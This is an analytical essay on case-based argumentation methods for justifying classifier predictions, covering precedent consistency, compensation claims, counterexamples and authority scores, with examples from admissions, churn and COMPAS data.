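The first dataset uses ages and numbers of prior offences from COMPAS but replaces the real outcomes with the outputs of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Being younger or having more prior offences therefore never helps a person avoid the prediction. Z3 confirmed that the case base forces "won't reoffend" for exactly the people to whom the rule gives that label. The case base forces "will reoffend" only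 where the rule predicts it, but leaves a few of those combinations undecided, such as a 70-year-old with four prior offences.

With the real outcomes, the same two features gave only 4.2% consistency, even though the directions were the same and criminologists would agree with them. Van Woerkom and colleagues explain that people who reoffend are not following precedent. An elderly woman with no record who commits a crime has little influence on what other convicts do. A low percentage therefore doesn't show that the directions are wrong, since the labels may not follow precedent.

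The Dutch tort data contain every combination of ten yes-or-no features. The label records whether someone has a duty to repair damage, which requires that their act caused the damage, is imputable to them, and is wrongful. Breaching a statute can count toward a duty, because it can make the act wrongful, or against one, because there is no duty if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage.

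Working through the rule shows that all 14 inconsistent cases (1.4%) result from this feature. Overall, a duty is less common among cases with a breach, so on the statistics a breach counts against a duty. But in seven pairs of cases, only the breach makes the act wrongful. In each pair, the case with the breach has a duty and forces the same label on its twin without the breach, which has none. The feature's two roles cause few inconsistencies here because most combinations fail the rule for some other reason.

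It has a much larger effect in the welfare data. The benefit is fictional and helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. Applicants must meet six conditions, covering pension age, contributions, marriage, residence, savings and distance. The hospital must be less than 50 away (the unit is unspecified) if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 away if the spouse is an out-patient. A greater distance therefore hurts the first group and helps the second. Across all cases these effects nearly cancel out, and distance had a correlation of 0.001 and a regression coefficient of −0.01. The two methods disagreed only about the sign of this feature, and that disagreement moved consistency from 71.1% to 48.5%. Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute the disagreement to chance, since a slightly different sample could have reversed either sign.

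The version with four features (sex, age, patient type and distance) is worse than its 67% suggests, because consistency was 86.4% for people who did not qualify and 0% for people who did. A single refused applicant forced a refusal for everybody. For example, suppose that, according to the statistics, being a woman, being older, having a spouse who is an in-patient and living further away all favour getting the benefit. The strongest possible applicant is a 100-year-old woman whose husband is an in-patient at a distance of 100. She does not qualify under the rule because the hospital is too far away, and since every other applicant is supposedly weaker, her refusal forces theirs.

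Removing patient type, distance and sex, and relabelling the cases by the remaining conditions, brought consistency to 100%. After Z3 supplied some missing cases, 19 precedents were enough to settle every possible application. Van Woerkom and colleagues removed sex because they thought it favours neither label by itself. Removing it seems unnecessary, because women qualify from 60 and men from 65, so being a woman never counts against an applicant.

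The a fortiori model fits monotone rules, under which a case never loses its label when a feature changes in that label's favour. Consistency does not require that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the two labels, although Van Woerkom and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well one can. Their own risk rule produces fully consistent data that no straight line can separate. The line would have to give a year of age more weight than an offence, because the rule predicts reoffending for a 20-year-old with no prior offences but not for a 21-year-old with one. It would also have to give one offence more weight than 44 years of age, because the rule predicts reoffending for a 68-year-old with four offences but not for a 24-year-old with three.

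### Alternatives to a direction taken from the data

An expert can set the tendencies instead. Van Woerkom and colleagues sum up the large literature on age and reoffending with the adage that "people age out of crime". Experts can also redefine a feature to give it a direction. They can replace blood pressure with its distance from the normal range, or combine patient type and distance into a single feature, "hospital at a qualifying distance". Using experts is probably the best solution where somebody knows enough, but the work grows with the number of features, and few people could rank every mushroom habitat by how strongly it suggests poison. The formal theory allows an expert to leave values unranked, but then a mushroom found in the woods could not serve as a precedent for one found among leaves, and the defender would have fewer precedents to use.

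Van Woerkom and colleagues also suggest taking the directions from the classifier being explained. The argument would then match the classifier more closely, but it would also include the classifier's mistakes. If a model had learned that good grades count against applicants, the explanation would present low grades as a strength, and the refused applicant would have a harder time spotting the error. And if a classifier treats purple differently in large and small mushrooms, there is no single direction to take from it.

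The direction can also depend on the context, for example by being set separately for large and small mushrooms. In the invented table, this gives the correct direction in both groups. However, each direction then rests on fewer cases (only ten small purple mushrooms), and someone has to find the right way to divide them. Peters and colleagues use context-dependent relations to specify which features outweigh which others in a given context, but they keep the tendencies the same everywhere.

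Finally, some methods do not assign tendencies to features. One example is AA-CBR, a family of argumentation methods whose recent members include the neural version in Gould and Toni's *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025). Such methods cannot get a feature's direction wrong, but they also give no way to argue that one case is stronger than another. Prakken and Ratsma point out that such a method can leave out a precedent that got the same label despite an extra factor against it, which is the kind of case one would cite in an a fortiori argument. In the original version of AA-CBR, two cases conflict only if they have exactly the same features and opposite labels, so a refused applicant who was better than an admitted one in every respect would not count as an inconsistency.

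## Whether the differences between the cases are outweighed

Suppose the classifier admits *g* (322, 7.8, research experience) and the defender cites *A* (310, 8.0, no research experience). Even if the defender is right about which way every feature points, *A* does not force the label for *g*, because *g* has a lower average. The second critical question is why *g* should still get the same label as *A*.

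The natural answer is that twelve extra points and some research experience make up for two tenths of a grade. In AF-CBA, this answer is a move in a short argument game, and the rules of the game determine when the defender has answered the question.

### Arguments that attack each other

The game comes from abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. The theory ignores the content of arguments and records only which of them attack which others. For *g* there are three arguments:

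- the citation: the university admitted *A*, so it should admit *g*;
- the objection: *g* has a lower grade average than *A*;
- the reply: *g*'s higher score and research experience make up for that.

The objection attacks the citation, the reply attacks the objection, and nothing attacks the reply.

The grounded extension is the most cautious standard answer to the question of which arguments a reasonable person should accept. To find it, you first accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject whatever those arguments attack. You then accept an argument if you have rejected all its attackers, reject whatever it attacks, and repeat until nothing changes. Here you accept the reply, reject the objection and therefore accept the citation. Without the reply, you would accept the objection and reject the citation. If two arguments attack each other and no other accepted argument attacks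 either of them, you accept neither.

A two-player game can test whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension. The defender (the "proponent" in this literature) puts the argument forward, and the players take turns attacking the last argument. The defender, unlike the opponent, may only use arguments that the attacked argument does not attack in return. A player with no move left loses. The argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, meaning that they can win whatever the opponent does.

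### Cite, object, reply

For features with ordered values, Prakken and Ratsma use this game with very few moves:

1. The defender cites a best precedent for the predicted label.
2. The opponent plays *Worse*, which lists every feature on which the focus case is weaker than the precedent. (The opponent may also cite a counterexample, which has its own reply.)
3. The defender plays *Compensates*, which names features on which the focus case is stronger and claims that they make up for the whole list.

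With *g*, the opponent lists only the average of 7.8, and the defender answers with the score of 322 and the research experience. No argument in the framework attacks a *Compensates* move, so the opponent has no reply and the defender wins.

Prakken and Ratsma treat the winning strategy as the explanation because it contains an answer to every attack the opponent could make on the citation. A reader sees a precedent, the points against using it, and the strengths that are supposed to outweigh those points.

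In one example from the churn data, the classifier predicts that a man will stay with the telecom company, and the program cites a woman who stayed. He has been a customer for three months less than she had, and his total costs are $21 lower. Both differences count as reasons to expect him to leave. The program also lists four differences that count as reasons to expect him to stay. He is male, shares the membership with a partner, pays $7 less per month, and uses automatic bank transfer instead of a mailed cheque.

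This gives a reader something specific to dispute. They might doubt that being male has much to do with loyalty, or point out that three months and $21 are probably one difference listed twice. But the program presents the four strengths together, so the reader can't tell which of them the defence depends on.

Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that the defender has a winning strategy for a precedent if and only if the precedent forces the label or the focus case's better values compensate for its worse ones. The proof seems to need the assumption that an extra strength never spoils a compensation. A program could therefore find the same explanations without playing the game, by checking a single relation between two cases. The dialogue may still be a good way to present the result to people, but the quality of the defence depends on the compensation claim.

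### Substitution and cancellation

When all the features are factors, Prakken and Ratsma's moves let the defender explain more fully why a difference doesn't matter. The opponent can object to either kind of relevant difference, a missing favourable factor (*MissingPro*) or a new unfavourable one (*NewCon*). The defender can answer either objection by substitution or cancellation.

Take the deception case again, in which the plaintiff won. The new dispute involves bribery instead of deception, and a product that competitors can reverse-engineer instead of information that is obtainable elsewhere. The other factors are the same. If the predicted label is a win for the plaintiff, the defender has these replies:

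| Objection | Reply by substitution | Reply by cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| *MissingPro*: this defendant did not deceive the plaintiff | Bribing an employee is also a questionable way to obtain a secret | The information is not obtainable elsewhere this time, so a point against the plaintiff has gone too |
| *NewCon*: competitors can reverse-engineer this product | The earlier information was obtainable elsewhere, which is a similar weakness | The bribery is a new point for the plaintiff and outweighs this one |

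A defender who uses substitution argues that the two cases are alike at a more general level, while one who uses cancellation admits a real difference and sets another against it. If several favourable factors are missing, the defender can substitute some and cancel the rest.

The rules seem to let the defender use the bribery twice, once to replace the deception and once to cancel the reverse-engineering. A judge might object to counting a single bribe twice. In the version with ordered values, the opponent lists all the weaknesses in one *Worse* move, and the defender has to answer them all at once. That version has only one kind of reply, because it leaves out why a difference doesn't matter. Prakken and Ratsma note that substitution and cancellation can still be used one level down, as grounds for a claim of compensation.

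### Editing the precedent

Prakken and Ratsma also read each reply as an instruction for editing the precedent. A substitution swaps one factor for another. To cancel a missing favourable factor, the defender deletes it from the precedent together with the unfavourable factor that is also missing from the focus case. To cancel a new unfavourable factor, the defender adds it to the precedent together with the favourable factor that outweighs it.

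If the defender uses both substitutions from the table, the deception case becomes an imaginary case with bribery, security measures, disclosure to outsiders and a product that competitors can reverse-engineer. The plaintiff still wins this imaginary case, and it has no relevant differences from the new dispute, so if it were in the case base, it would force a win for the plaintiff in the new dispute.

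With ordered values, the defender copies values from the focus case into the precedent. Which values they copy depends on which strengths they rely on. For *g* and *A* there are four possibilities:

| Strengths that supposedly compensate | Test score | Grade average | Research experience | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score and research | 322 | 7.8 | yes | admitted |
| score | 322 | 7.8 | no | admitted |
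| research | 310 | 7.8 | yes | admitted |
| none | 310 | 7.8 | no | admitted |

Each of these imaginary applicants forces admission for *g*, but some are harder to accept than others, because a defender who relies on fewer strengths has to assume more about other applicants. The applicant in the last row would also force admission for everybody else with at least 310 and 7.8, with or without research experience. If the university had refused someone with 315, 7.9 and no research, that refusal would contradict the last row but none of the others.

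The table follows Prakken and Ratsma's formal definition, which copies both the weaker values and the strengths named in the reply. Their informal summary, like van Woerkom and colleagues' version, copies only the weaker values. Copying only those always produces the last row, even if the defender relied on the score and the research. The formal definition seems better, because a defender who says that 322 points make up for a lower average hasn't said that 310 would be enough.

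Prakken and Ratsma prove that if the past cases do not force the opposite label, the edited precedent always forces the classifier's output. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the first row of the table has exactly *g*'s values. Anyone who accepts that imaginary precedent has already accepted that the university should admit someone just like *g*. The edit makes the defender's assumption precise but gives no reason to believe it.

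### A game the defender can always win

Prakken and Ratsma call a framework explanation-complete if every objection that points to a difference has a reply. They prove that in such a framework the defender has a winning strategy with any best precedent, as long as at least one past case is citable. A past case is citable if it has the predicted label and the focus case matches or beats it on at least one feature.

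The compensating set may be empty, so that the defender always has a reply. When it is empty, the defender says that the weaknesses don't matter, without pointing to any strength.

The defender can sometimes make a perfectly good defence without naming any strengths. An applicant who differs from *A* only in having one point less has no strengths over *A*, but "one point doesn't matter" is more convincing than many defences with a long list of strengths.

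This move is a problem because the defender can make it however large the difference is. Suppose the classifier refuses *f*, who has 318 points, an average of 8.4 and research experience, and is better than *A* on every feature. Suppose also that the university once refused somebody with 290 points, an average of 7.0 and research experience. The defender of the new refusal can cite that person because the two applicants are equal on research. If the opponent objects that *f* has 28 more points and an average 1.4 higher, the defender can win by replying that this doesn't matter.

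A winning strategy therefore does not show that the label is sensible. As long as the case base contains a citable precedent for each label, the defender could have won for either, so a win does not distinguish good outputs from bad ones. If a company told *f* only that its refusal was "justified" in this sense, *f* would have good reason to feel cheated.

Prakken and Ratsma concede that such a justification is "weak", but reply that it at least shows the user what accepting the output would involve. In the example, the edited precedent is a refused applicant with 318, 8.4 and research experience, which contradicts the admission of *A*. The user learns that the past cases force the opposite label and that defending this refusal would make the case base inconsistent. When the past cases force neither label, the edit shows which trade-off the user would have to accept. Accordingly, Prakken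 and Ratsma's churn explanation is conditional, with the label "stay" forced *if* the other differences can compensate for the ones that make the man less likely to stay.

The reply is fair, but it means that the explanation's value lies only in what the winning strategy contains, not in the fact that one exists. An applicant who reads that the refusal depends on ignoring 28 points and 1.4 grades has strong grounds for an appeal, but would not see those grounds if the interface reported only who won the game.

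### What entitles the defender to claim compensation

Prakken and Ratsma deliberately leave open which strengths compensate for which weaknesses, which is why they call their model "top-level". Their experiments allowed every compensation, as van Woerkom and colleagues point out. A stricter system needs a rule that permits some claims of compensation and rejects others.

Van Woerkom and colleagues consider what properties such a rule should have. It seems reasonable that adding a strength should never undo a compensation, and that strengths which make up for several weaknesses should also make up for any one of them. They also consider a riskier third property, that separate compensations can be combined. If research experience makes up for a lower score, and also for a lower average, this property implies that the same research experience makes up for both together, so it is used twice,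 as the bribery was.

Van Woerkom and colleagues also object that Prakken and Ratsma's definition of compensation depends only on the focus case's values. In their example, a 45-year-old with four prior offences is a precedent for "high risk", and the focus case is a 50-year-old with five. Being older makes the label less appropriate, but one might well dismiss a difference of five years. A rule that lets five offences make up for an age of 50 would do so even if the person in the precedent were 20. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore propose a relation between complete cases, so that compensation can depend on the size of the difference. For admissions, such a relation could accept an average of 7.8 when compared with *A*'s 8.0 but reject it when compared with a precedent's 9.5.

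#### Hierarchies and values

One source of such rules is a factor hierarchy like CATO's, which allowed Mason to offer his security measures in place of Bryce's non-disclosure agreement. Prakken and colleagues remark that someone could build a different hierarchy from the same basic factors, and that people could argue about where a factor belongs. Most training data come with no hierarchy. For the churn data, somebody would have to decide, for example, whether automatic payment and a long contract are both signs of commitment.

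Values can also support the claim that a difference is outweighed. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that the bribery could outweigh the reverse-engineering because a decision for the plaintiff promotes honesty, a decision for the defendant promotes economic competition, and honesty matters more. The opponent can then dispute the ranking of the two values, which is a more interesting argument than whether bribery "compensates" for reverse-engineering.

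A ranking of values can explain why one feature outweighs another when somebody makes the decision for reasons. A university, for example, might value research potential over marks. But nobody decides whether a mushroom is poisonous, so such a ranking can't explain why its odour should outweigh the colour of its cap. The defender needs evidence about which features matter more in that case.

#### Rules from experts

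In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) base compensation on preference relations between sets of features. If one set outweighs another, strengths in the first make up for weaknesses in the second. The values of both cases are known, so the preference is the only premise left to dispute.

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether an incident was an act of terrorism. More casualties favour that label, and a more sophisticated weapon counts against it. The precedent had 5 casualties and an unsophisticated weapon, while the new incident has 10 casualties and a highly sophisticated weapon. An expert might say that four or more casualties outweigh the weapon's sophistication. Other preferences might depend on a combined total, such as at least ten people killed or wounded, or hold only in a certain place and period.

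Experts can also add exceptions. The preference for casualties might fail if the weapon is extremely sophisticated, and that exception might fail if there are at least 30 casualties. These arguments form a second framework underneath the main game, and the defender may claim compensation only if the claim is in that framework's grounded extension. This fixes a weakness of the original game, in which the opponent could never challenge a *Compensates* move.

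An expert can support even an empty compensation by stating that certain differences are irrelevant in a particular context. Peters and colleagues still allow unsupported ones, so that every output can be defended, and call this "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary".

#### Preferences learned from data

Experts may not have such rules ready, so Peters and colleagues also extract preferences from the data and the classifier. Their method has three steps:

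1. RIPPER, a program that learns short if-then rules, finds rules that predict the label. The "if" part of each rule defines a context.
2. For the past cases in that context, SHAP scores measure how much each feature influenced the classifier's output. The method squares the scores, averages them over the cases, and adds up the averages for each set of features.
3. One set outweighs another in that context if its total is sufficiently larger.

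A threshold δ (delta) determines what "sufficiently" means. If *B* is the set of features on which the focus case is better, *W* the set on which it is worse, and Φ the total importance of a set, then *B* outweighs *W* when

(Φ(*B*) − Φ(*W*)) / Φ(*W*) > δ.

In 2026, Peters and colleagues added a simpler global version, which drops the rules and contexts and sums the absolute SHAP importance of the features over the whole case base. They set δ to 2, so the better set must be more than three times as important as the worse one.

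To see how the two versions can disagree, suppose that RIPPER has learned the rule "if the test score is at least 320 and the applicant has research experience, then admitted". Two past applicants fit the rule, and so does *g*. The numbers are invented:

| Size of SHAP scores | Test score | Research experience | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole case base | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| First applicant who fits the rule | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
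| Second applicant who fits the rule | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Compared with *A*, *g* is better on score and research and worse on grades. In the global version, the better set has a total of 0.40 and the worse set 0.20. The relative difference is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 1, which is below 2, so the defender cannot claim compensation.

In the version with contexts, the average squared scores are 0.17 for the test score, 0.01 for research and 0.04 for grades. The relative difference is (0.18 − 0.04) / 0.04 = 3.5, so here the defender may claim that the differences are outweighed. The result is this high partly because, in this context, the test score mattered more for these two applicants than it usually does, and partly because the scores are squared. Without squaring, the totals in the same context would be 0.50 and 0.20, the relative difference would be 1.5, and the claim would fail. It would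 be hard to explain to an applicant why their defence depends on squaring the scores.

Adding up scores can also count the same strength twice when features overlap. For example, someone with a high score on one English test will probably do well on another. The 2025 method therefore includes an argument that blocks a preference if two features in the better set are too strongly correlated. The definition of the global version doesn't include this check.

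Peters and colleagues tried the 2025 method on the Global Terrorism Database, with a classifier that predicts whether an incident was a suicide attack. One rule covers bombings in 2013 and 2014 with fewer than two perpetrators. In that context, the number of terrorists killed and the year have a combined importance of 5.85, compared with 0.34 for the number of wounded and the amount of ransom. The relative difference is about 16, so the first pair easily outweighs the second.

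They describe the method as a way to discover domain knowledge, but it's doubtful that "the year outweighs the ransom" is domain knowledge. It may be more a fact about the classifier than about terrorism. They want experts to review the results, which is realistic for the 56 rules that RIPPER found in a stable form but not for all of the preferences, which could number as many as 115,192. They suggest inspecting only the strongest preferences.

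The learned preferences also ignore the size of the differences between two cases. If the test score outweighs grades, one extra point on the test makes up for any shortfall in grades. The contexts don't solve this, because their conditions concern the focus case's values, not its distance from the precedent.

Another difficulty is that the SHAP scores come from the classifier whose output the defender is trying to justify. Peters and colleagues chose this to keep the argument close to the classifier. Van Woerkom and colleagues give a reason in favour, warning that a justification risks becoming a rationalization if it doesn't reflect the real reasons for a decision. But if the classifier gives far too much weight to how customers pay their bills, the learned preferences will too, and the defender will present the mistake as a reason. An expert's rule could expose the mistake, though it would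 be further from what the classifier does.

Learned preferences at least make it possible for the defender to lose. When Peters and colleagues used the game as a classifier in 2026, they dropped empty compensation and checked for which labels the defender could still win. On the churn data, with the version that uses contexts, the defender could win for exactly one label in 71% of cases, for both labels in 16%, and for neither in 13%. With the global version, the defender could win for both labels in 81% of cases.

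Some of those double wins may come from past cases that force both labels. But the game also lets the defender try another best precedent when a compensation claim fails, and each precedent has its own strengths and weaknesses relative to the focus case. With thousands of customers to choose from, the defender of either label has a good chance of finding a precedent whose advantages happen to fall on features that have little importance in the classifier.

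## Counterexamples and conflicting labels

Besides listing the precedent's differences from the focus case, an opponent can cite a past case with the opposite label. The third critical question is whether some past case supports the opposite output at least as well as the precedent supports the predicted one.

To see what such a case can do, add a refused applicant, *B*, to the admissions example:

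| | Test score | Grade average | Research experience | Label | Forced label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 310 | 8.0 | no | admitted | both |
| *B* | 325 | 8.5 | yes | refused | both |
| *C* | 300 | 7.5 | no | refused | refused |
| *f* | 318 | 8.4 | yes | | both |
| *g* | 322 | 7.8 | yes | | refused |

*B* had a higher score and average than *f* and *g*, and the same research experience, so *B* forces a refusal for both. This settles *g*, which *A* had left open. For *f*, the refusal contradicts *A*, which still forces admission.

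*A* and *B* also contradict each other. *f* is at least as good as *A* and no better than *B*, so *B* must be at least as good as *A*, and *A* therefore forces admission for *B*, whom the university refused. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) prove in *When Precedents Clash* that two past cases always contradict each other in this way when they force opposite labels for a new one. Van Woerkom and colleagues show that a case base is therefore consistent exactly when it does not force both labels for any possible case.

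### How much a counterexample proves

Let *D*(*c*, *f*) be the set of relevant differences between a past case *c* and the focus case *f*. In Prakken and Ratsma's definition of attack in AF-CBA, a past case *c*₂ attacks another past case *c*₁ if they have opposite labels and *D*(*c*₁, *f*) is not a strict subset of *D*(*c*₂, *f*). For a counterexample, the relevant differences are the features on which the focus case supports the counterexample's label less strongly than the counterexample does.

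The idea is that the closer case should win, so a counterexample can't attack a precedent that has only some of the counterexample's differences. But Prakken and Ratsma also prove that if both cases have relevant differences, neither set of differences contains the other.

Suppose, setting *B* aside, that the classifier admits *g* and the defender cites *A*. The opponent cites *R*, an applicant with 290 points, an average of 7.0 and research experience, whom the university refused. *A*'s only relevant difference is its average of 8.0, which is better than *g*'s. *R*'s relevant differences are its score and its average, which are both worse than *g*'s. A precedent's relevant differences always favour the predicted label more than the focus case's values do, and a counterexample's always favour it less. No value can do both, so the two sets of differences never overlap.

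As a result, *A* and *R* attack each other, although *R*'s refusal is almost no evidence about *g*, who has 32 more points and an average 0.8 higher. A refused applicant one point below *g* would count just as much. In AF-CBA, a counterexample with relevant differences shows little more than that the university refused an applicant. HYPO, by contrast, required a counterexample to be just as close to the dispute as the precedent.

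A counterexample without relevant differences is a serious objection, because it forces the opposite label. There are four combinations:

| Precedent has relevant differences | Counterexample has relevant differences | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | precedent attacks counterexample | *A* and *R*, for *f* |
| yes | yes | each attacks the other | *A* and *R*, for *g* |
| no | no | each attacks the other | *A* and *B*, for *f* |
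| yes | no | counterexample attacks precedent | *A* and *B*, for *g* |

### The *Transformed* reply

The defender may only make one-way attacks, so they can't answer *R* by citing *A* again. Prakken and Ratsma give them another move, *Transformed*, which uses the precedent as edited by the defender's claims of compensation. If the defender relies on *g*'s score and research, the edited precedent is the imaginary admitted applicant with 322, 7.8 and research experience, who has no relevant differences from *g*. Prakken and Ratsma argue that the counterexample then "loses its force", because it is not a counterexample to the edited case.

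That is correct for *R*. Under the attack rule, a case with relevant differences can't attack a case that has none. But the reply leaves out the obvious answer that *R* was a much weaker applicant than *g*. The formal rules don't let the defender say this, because *Worse* attacks only precedents with the predicted label.

Peters and colleagues do allow it in an example dialogue. Their classifier predicts that a customer, Charlie, will stay. The opponent cites Bob, who left. The defender points out that Bob, unlike Charlie, had an expensive subscription. The opponent replies that Bob had received a gift and Charlie hadn't, and the defender answers that Charlie, unlike Bob, attended a recent event. Readers learn from this exchange why Bob may be a poor guide to Charlie, which they would not have learned from *Transformed*.

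Prakken and Ratsma's argument fails against *B*. The edited version of *A* has no relevant differences from *g*, but *B* has none either, so by their own rule *B* still attacks the edited version. Anyone who accepts the imaginary applicant has to believe that the university would admit someone with 322 and 7.8 after refusing someone with 325 and 8.5.

*A* has no relevant differences from *f*, so the defender has nothing to edit. When the opponent cites *B*, the defender "transforms" *A* into itself and wins. Someone defending a refusal of *f* could have won in the same way by citing *B*. So the reply works against a weak counterexample, provided the compensation is plausible, but doesn't address a strong one. To answer *B*, the defender needs a reason to trust *A* more than *B*.

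### How often past cases conflict

Inconsistent cases, those for which another case forces the opposite label, always come in pairs like *A* and *B*. Among *A*, *B* and *C*, only *C* is consistent, so this tiny case base is 33% consistent, and removing either *A* or *B* would bring it to 100%. Prakken and Ratsma measured both things on their full datasets:

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
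| Consistent cases | 98.82% | 48.38% | 79.80% |
| Removals that restore consistency | 26 (0.32%) | 798 (11.35%) | 16 (3.20%) |

The values in the second row are much smaller than the inconsistent share because one unusual case can contradict hundreds of ordinary ones. In the admission data, about 100 applicants are inconsistent, but removing 16 makes the rest consistent.

The percentages also depend on the size of the case base, because adding customers can create new contradictions but never removes existing ones. In a random sample of 500 customers, 84.2% were consistent. Comparisons of consistency between datasets therefore need to account for their sizes.

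When van Woerkom and colleagues repeated the measurement with Pearson correlation, their results were nearly the same for mushrooms and admissions, but 59.2% of the churn customers were consistent. They attribute the higher churn figure to their removal of duplicate customers, but this can explain at most a small part of the difference. Their data has only 22 fewer rows, and the remaining copy of each duplicate still forces everything that the deleted copy did. Removing duplicates could therefore change the number of consistent customers by at most 22, but the two results differ by about 750. Some other difference in how the two teams prepared the data seems a more likely cause.

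They found far more conflict in COMPAS, the data on reoffending, where only 8.1% of 5,873 people were consistent. One of the inconsistent cases was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail on a felony charge, who did not reoffend. His case forces "won't reoffend" for 1,765 people who did. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences and no time in jail, who did reoffend. Her case forces "will reoffend" for 2,296 people who didn't. Together, these two cases conflict with about three quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent cases. Deleting them would not make the data consistent, though. Peters and colleagues had to delete 1,268 cases from a COMPAS sample of 6,000 to achieve that.

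Consistency is related to how well classifiers perform. Prakken and Ratsma's best classifier for the churn data, a logistic regression, had an F1 score of 0.891 on consistent customers and 0.722 on inconsistent ones. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of cases with that label that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. Prakken and Ratsma conclude that telling users whether a focus case is consistent can be useful.

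Part of this gap follows from the definition. A customer is inconsistent if their actual label contradicts another case, so the group includes everyone who behaved unlike similar customers, and a classifier will tend to get those people wrong. A new customer's actual label isn't known yet, but a program can check whether the past cases force both labels, as they do for *f*, or force the label opposite to the prediction, as they would if a classifier admitted *g*. Either result is a sensible warning to show, but the two F1 scores don't measure how well that warning would work.

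### Why the labels conflict

The simplest cause is a wrong label. Peters and colleagues mention annotators who make mistakes or disagree with each other. A clerk at the university may have accidentally entered *B* as refused.

The table may also lack a feature that mattered. *B* might have had a terrible reference letter, in which case the refusal was reasonable and has no bearing on an applicant with good references. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, give an example from court cases about drug searches of stopped cars, where one factor is "vehicle contents suggest drugs". Some cases with only this factor went one way, while others with this factor and several more favouring the same side went the other way. According to the written descriptions, the outcomes differed because the factor stood for strong signs in the first group, such as visible white powder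 on the driver, and weak ones in the second, such as a faint odour. Morello and Ciabattoni expect that splitting the factor in two would remove the inconsistency.

Dropping features has the reverse effect, as Peters and colleagues warn. Without the column for grades, *A* would force admission for *g* as well, and the precedents would then force both admission and rejection for *g*. People often remove features to keep explanations short, which can create conflicts like this one.

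Labels can conflict without any mistake or omission. Two judges may rank the same values differently, and one judge may decide a borderline case differently on different days. Customers with identical contracts may want different things. Prakken and Ratsma use such differences to explain their results. They say that customers' preferences vary widely, admissions officers share more of their values, and the mushroom labels reflect biological facts.

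This is plausible in general, but their datasets are weak evidence for it. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that the churn data describe a fictional company, and quote the admission data's author as saying that at least some of the values were a "random assignment". Conflicts between fictional customers need not reflect anyone's preferences. Wrong tendencies can also create conflicts, as they did in the welfare data.

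### Deleting cases

The most direct remedy is to delete cases until the rest are consistent. Prakken and Ratsma calculated how many deletions this would take but kept every case in their experiments. Peters and colleagues prefer to use the whole training set, arguing that deletion weakens the justification and makes the method less transparent.

The admissions example suggests a further objection. Deleting either *A* or *B* alone restores consistency, so the aim of deleting as few cases as possible doesn't help to choose between them. But the choice affects the applicants. Deleting *B* leaves past cases that force admission for *f* and leave *g* undecided, whereas deleting *A* leaves cases that force refusal for both. An applicant who hears that there are no counterexamples should be able to find out whether someone deleted them.

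Deletion makes sense when somebody has checked the case and found an error, though correcting the label would be better still.

### Scoring a precedent's authority

Peters and colleagues keep all the cases and give each a score between 0 and 1, its *authoritativeness*, which measures how far the rest of the case base supports it. When the case base is consistent, the defender can say that cases like this always get a certain label. When it is inconsistent, the score is supposed to express that they usually do.

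For a past case *c*, let *n*ₐ(*c*) be the number of cases with the same label that are at least as strong for that label as *c*, including *c* itself. Let *n*_d(*c*) be the number of cases that are also at least as strong for *c*'s label but have the opposite one. Peters and colleagues define two basic scores:

relative: *r*(*c*) = *n*ₐ(*c*) / (*n*ₐ(*c*) + *n*_d(*c*))

absolute: *a*(*c*) = *n*ₐ(*c*) / (number of cases in the case base)

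The relative score ignores how common such cases are, and they think that an obscure case should have less authority than a common one. They therefore combine the two, either by multiplying them or by taking a weighted harmonic mean:

α(*c*) = (1 + β²) · *r*(*c*) · *a*(*c*) / (β² · *r*(*c*) + *a*(*c*))

The parameter β sets the relative importance of the two scores. With β = 1, which gave the best results, they count equally.

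Suppose the university has ten past applicants. They are *A*, *B* and *C*; six admitted applicants who are at least as good as *A* and no better than *B* on every feature; and a star applicant, *S*, whom the university admitted with 340 points, an average of 9.8 and research experience.

| | *n*ₐ | *n*_d | Relative | Absolute | Product | Harmonic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (admitted) | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
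| *B* (refused) | 2 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| *S* (admitted) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

*A* has far more support than *B*, which seems right. Eight of the nine people at least as good as *A* got in. *B* was refused, but seven of the nine people no better than *B* got in. This gives the defender of *f* a reason to prefer *A*.

Strangely, *S* has a lower harmonic score than *B*, even though nobody has ever contradicted the admission of *S*. Its score is low because few applicants are good enough to count as support.

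Peters and colleagues tested the scores on six datasets. The table compares the original method with the harmonic score. A conflicting forcing occurs each time a precedent forces the opposite of a case's own label.

| Dataset | Conflicting forcings, before → after | Deletions needed, before → after | Average number of best precedents, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 496 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 105.7 → 106.0 |
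| Churn | 19,484 → 4 | 593 → 2 | 33.7 → 43.3 |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 62,600 → 16 | 1,010 → 7 | 29.0 → 44.2 |
| Missed medical appointments | 333,584 → 0 | 894 → 0 | 236.0 → 246.6 |
| COMPAS | 492,176 → 0 | 1,268 → 0 | 284.4 → 286.8 |
| Online payment fraud | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 62.5 → 68.0 |

These improvements are large, but the printed definition doesn't seem able to produce them. It changes only the choice of best precedent. A precedent now loses its place to another with the same label only if the other has fewer relevant differences and at least as much authority. A precedent that forces a label has no relevant differences, so it always keeps its place, whatever its score. *B* would therefore still force a refusal for *f*. The experiments presumably also compared the authority of cases with opposite labels, which would let *A* overrule *B*.

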